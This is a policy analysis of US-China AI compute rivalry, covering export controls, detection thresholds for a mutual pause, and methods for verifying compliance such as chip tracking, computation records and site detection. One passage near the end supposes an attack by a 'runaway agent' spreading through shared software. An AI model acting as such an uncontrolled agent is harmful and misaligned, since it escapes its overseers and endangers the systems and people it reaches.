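Export controls are the clearest case of a government restricting compute to hold a rival back. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. That summer it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent.

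In November 2026 the government tightened controls again with a rule that requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever they are, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

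Chip sales to China are hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all prize. Suppose the US government earned $10 billion from its share of the sales, and each percentage point of America's odds of winning were worth $250 billion. The sales would then be a bad deal if they lowered those odds by more than 0.04 of a percentage point.

Supporters of the sales reply that selling could preserve America's lead for longer, because Chinese companies that keep using Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy from Huawei and improve its products. Beijing seems to take this possibility seriously, since it has discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips that Washington approved. That is good evidence that China cares about independence. It is also evidence against an all-out sprint to AGI, because a government that expected the next year or two to be decisive would take every good chip it could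 get.

Despite chip controls, about $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. If the figure is right, these chips are worth about a seventh of what Anthropic has to pay in one year. They would help a Chinese laboratory considerably but wouldn't close the gap in compute.

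In Jensen and colleagues' terms, export controls make compute more expensive for China alone. Jensen and colleagues didn't model this, but their reasoning suggests that the controls could be dangerous if they left China behind but still able to compete, because a developer in that position has the most reason to neglect safety.

### Whether public compute provokes rivals

Large public data centres could worsen the security dilemma, since rivals can't tell how a government will use them. Governments already cite each other's programmes to justify their own. The EU presents its gigafactories as a way to catch up with the United States and China, and the House report proposes to "Build the American Alternative" in response to Chinese state support.

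But these reactions have mostly produced more industrial policy. China founded its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, so it would probably be spending heavily on chips even without those controls. A programme's purpose and organisation may alarm a rival more than its size. Genesis publishes a list of its hundreds of small projects. A single secret laboratory with the same $5 billion and orders to reach AGI first would be much more provocative, and is closer to what the commission recommended in 2024.

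### Whether public ownership would make restraint easier

Private companies that have promised to pay for compute have a strong reason to oppose a pause. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its compute bill for the next twelve months. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but unless sales kept growing, it couldn't cover that bill, let alone pay its staff. Amodei has called for slower development anyway. Anthropic's investors might be less willing to accept a slowdown, and a government that ordered a pause might have to compensate them.

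A state that owned the data centres could use them for something else without compensating shareholders. Two governments that each owned most of their country's compute could carry out an agreement without first persuading a dozen companies.

Public ownership makes restraint easier for a government that already wants it, but it also makes racing easier. It would also give officials direct control of whatever the data centres produced, which adds to Katzke and Futerman's worry about a coup. A foreign rival would have more reason to regard the compute as military. Public projects also develop their own defenders, as the American atomic bomb project did when it continued after Germany had dropped out.

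A government can attach conditions to its funding and get some of the same control without owning anything. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers receive cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. The discount would have to be large enough that a developer couldn't afford to refuse it. A government might be able to offer that to a start-up that can't pay for its own data centre, but for the companies closest to AGI it would take tens of billions of dollars a year.

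## Whether each side could check the other's restraint

A government that controlled its country's data centres could order a pause, but its rival would want proof that the work had stopped. Abraham and colleagues point out that a threat to punish cheating works only if countries can detect the cheating. Their model has no term for detection, so the calculation below adds one.

### How good the checking has to be

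Suppose two countries have agreed to pause and one secretly accelerates. With probability *d*, the other country catches it in time and races too. The cheater then has no better chance of winning than before, but it faces the danger of a race. If the other country notices nothing, the cheater gets the full benefit of racing alone. Cheating pays only if:

**(1 − d)(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

In the RAND example, racing alone was worth 16 before subtracting the expected harm, *c*, of 10. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 37.5 percent. With these numbers, deterring cheating doesn't require perfect verification, which Wagman considers impossible.

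A larger prize raises the threshold:

| First-mover advantage | Gain from undetected cheating, before harm | Detection needed if *c* = 10 | Detection needed if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 37.5% | None |
| 200 | 40 | 75% | 50% |
| 800 | 160 | 94% | 87.5% |

Someone who thinks the winner takes everything will therefore want nearly perfect checks, unless they also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

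Detection that is 37.5 percent reliable is enough only for a country that is already sure its rival will comply. A country with doubts also has to consider the risk that its rival will cheat. It should keep the pause if it thinks the chance of its rival complying is above (1 − *d*) × 16/*c*. With a *c* of 10, it needs to be 80 percent confident if detection is 50 percent reliable, but only 16 percent confident if detection is 90 percent reliable.

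The calculation assumes that the rival responds to cheating by racing. If the rival only protested and the cheater went back to the pause, the cheater would lose nothing by being caught and would gain from cheating at any detection rate below 100 percent. False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest country had a 20 percent chance of setting off a race through a false alarm, the detection rate would have to be above 50 percent.

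### What inspectors would look for

An agreement to slow AI would probably limit large training runs, the chips available for them, and research aimed at making AI improve itself. Large training runs are the easiest of these to check because they occupy thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and confirming that there are no undeclared ones.

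They describe six largely independent ways for each side to check the other's restraint: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Three independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of catching a cheater would together have a 66 percent chance. The combined chance is lower if one trick, such as moving chips to a secret site, defeats several methods at once.

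| Method | What it can detect | How it could fail | What it exposes | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggling or faked locations | Size and rough location of chip stocks | Physical counts, yes; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites | Little from satellites, more from electricity records | Yes |
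| On-site inspections | Missing chips and forbidden work | Restricted access, or work moved elsewhere | Possibly models, code and military projects | Yes, if governments allow them |
| Records of what chips computed | Training disguised as permitted work | False records or tampering | Code and data, unless the checks are confidential | Small pilots |
| Limits on links between chips | Connections that would allow a large training run | Hidden cables, or training that needs less communication | Layout of the data centre | Probably, with small changes to existing equipment |
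| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Loyal or frightened staff | Whatever the person knows | Yes |

In a remote location check, a chip exchanges signed messages with servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake its location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for, which could be ready in about a year. They designed these checks for American export controls but think the checks could also help to monitor an international agreement.

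Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. To make that checkable, a data centre could keep records of its work, and inspectors could re-run a sample to see whether they got the same results. If 1 percent of the records were false, re-running 100 of them at random would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of picking at least one false record. To find work missing from the records, inspectors would also add up the recorded chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if its records covered only 95 percent of that time, the missing 5 percent would be enough to run 500 chips all month.

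Limiting the links between chips would reveal less, because inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently share a large training run with other groups.

Technical experts disagree about how soon verification could work. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors with simple tools and access to staff and hardware could make secret training runs extremely difficult. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

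The two views differ mainly over secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work they won't show to foreigners. They therefore want special monitoring hardware and a data centre, checked by both sides, for running confidential tests. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so a pause could start much sooner if both governments feared a catastrophe enough to let inspectors in.

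Some of the missing technology is now being piloted. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system for re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test bed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting these tools because it builds them. A single rack is also far simpler than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

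### Better algorithms

Research is much harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

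These advances reduce the number of chips needed to break the agreement. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips today and better methods halved that number every year, it would need fewer than 10,000 within four years. A limit that once covered only a few enormous sites would then have to cover many ordinary ones.

A secret laboratory would still have trouble using its discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods by reviewing the code for all large training runs.

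The people who can do this research are also fairly few, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Scher lists 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at exposing secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants and their families, and could pay informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but he calls this speculative.

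Automating AI research weakens these measures, because a secret project then needs chips but hardly any researchers, and so has fewer potential informants. An agreement on research would therefore be easier to check if countries reached it soon, as OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the shorter tasks its researchers give them.

### Hidden sites and missing chips

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling plants. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site of roughly 1 megawatt has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one of roughly 100 kilowatts fits in a shipping container.

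A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

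A state might try to hide a data center under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, which they couldn't easily do in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Building the site would also require shipyards and cable-laying vessels that other countries can watch. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

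Keeping track of new chips is more promising because few companies make the key parts. Only three, for example, make the high-speed memory that advanced chips need. Chips already sold are harder to track. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough to fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Investigators who know who owns a chip also don't necessarily know where it is.

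If registers that track chips stopped states from secretly diverting new ones, a hidden stock would shrink as its chips broke down. But better algorithms could more than make up for the lost chips, so the inspectors' position wouldn't necessarily improve over time.

### A dash near the end

Checks that are good enough today may not be good enough when AGI is close. The threshold depends on catching a cheater *in time*, and the time available shrinks. Suppose inspectors need six months to discover and confirm cheating, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month once the cheating starts:

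| Average time the cheater needs to reach AGI | Chance that inspectors catch it first |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% |
| 1 year | 61% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 3 months | 14% |

Inspectors who would easily deter cheating when AGI is five years away would fall just short of the 37.5 percent threshold when it is six months away. States would then have reason to cheat near the end, which is the late rush Tan expects monitoring to provoke. If the inspectors needed only one month, their chance of catching a cheater in the six-month case would rise to 85 percent, so faster checks could help more than more thorough ones.

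The other remedy is to keep both countries further from AGI. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a similar approach, limiting Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that making enough material for a bomb would take about a year. An AI agreement could keep chips in small, separate groups, or keep some switched off under constant watch, so that a cheater would need months to assemble a large cluster.

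### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

Inspectors might learn how advanced a rival's AI is, as well as whether the rival is keeping its promise. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what such knowledge does to a race between two states. They add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where performance is capability minus safety level:

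**Chance of winning = e^(m × own performance) / [e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance)]**

The quantity *m* measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95 percent chance when *m* is 6. A state therefore gains more by skimping on safety when the race is more decisive.

If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less and take more care, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger in most races, though the second is stronger when the race is very decisive and the states are very hostile. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

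Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that haste. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and hurried to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and building more missiles isn't the same as neglecting safety.

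The United States and China are close in AI, and some officials believe the winner will take nearly everything. Under those conditions, publishing each side's progress could make things worse. But these states, like Armstrong's teams, choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to enforce a pause. Inspectors could also confirm that a country had held no forbidden training run without revealing how capable its models were, but its rival would then have less warning of a last-minute rush to build AGI.

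### Three arms control precedents

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control every mine and plant that could contribute to an atomic bomb. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and objected to opening its territory and giving up its veto.

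The plan failed mainly over who had to give something up first. China might similarly object to opening its data centres while American companies kept their lead.

Negotiators avoided that argument in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by leaving inspections out. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that much of the work went on in closed cities missing from most maps. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

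A whistleblower exposed the cheating, but about 15 years late. The United States could accept the risk of undetected cheating. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought that they had little military value and that it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A government that expects AGI to decide everything couldn't accept the same risk.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked much better. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched, and each kept a permanent inspection post outside a missile factory in the other country. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with making the treaty possible. For example, the Soviet Union could keep its SS-25 missile but not the similar SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without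 opening the canisters. The inspections stopped in 2001, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts these physical measurements with AI, where no instrument can show in advance that a system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits how dangerous a model may be, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits chips, which inspectors can count. Even so, one hidden data centre might be enough to win a race to AGI, whereas a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance of power in 1987.

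### What the two countries could agree on now

Some agreements are useful even if the other side breaks all its other commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share safety tests and safeguards. The United States may be ahead in developing them, but the next breakthrough could come from China, which has four years' experience regulating AI through compulsory registration and testing. Harack and colleagues think countries could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI's risks, provided the country sharing that knowledge can tolerate the risk that the other might misuse it.

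*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) proposes that the two countries cooperate on cyber incidents involving AI. An attack by a runaway agent could spread through software that both countries use, so each has reason to warn the other. Neither would have to slow down or share its best models. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September could serve this purpose.

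The two governments could also test verification methods together before they agree on any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped later agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). A similar test for AI might use a small computing cluster with no secret models on it, where each side's engineers would try to fool the other's monitoring devices. Most of these devices need years of development, so starting early would be valuable even if neither government wanted a pause yet.

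As a more ambitious first step, both countries could declare every data centre above 10 megawatts. Satellites can already find most of these, so the declarations would reveal few secrets, and each side could check much of the other's without sending inspectors. Declarations wouldn't slow either country down, but they would give later inspectors a list to start from.
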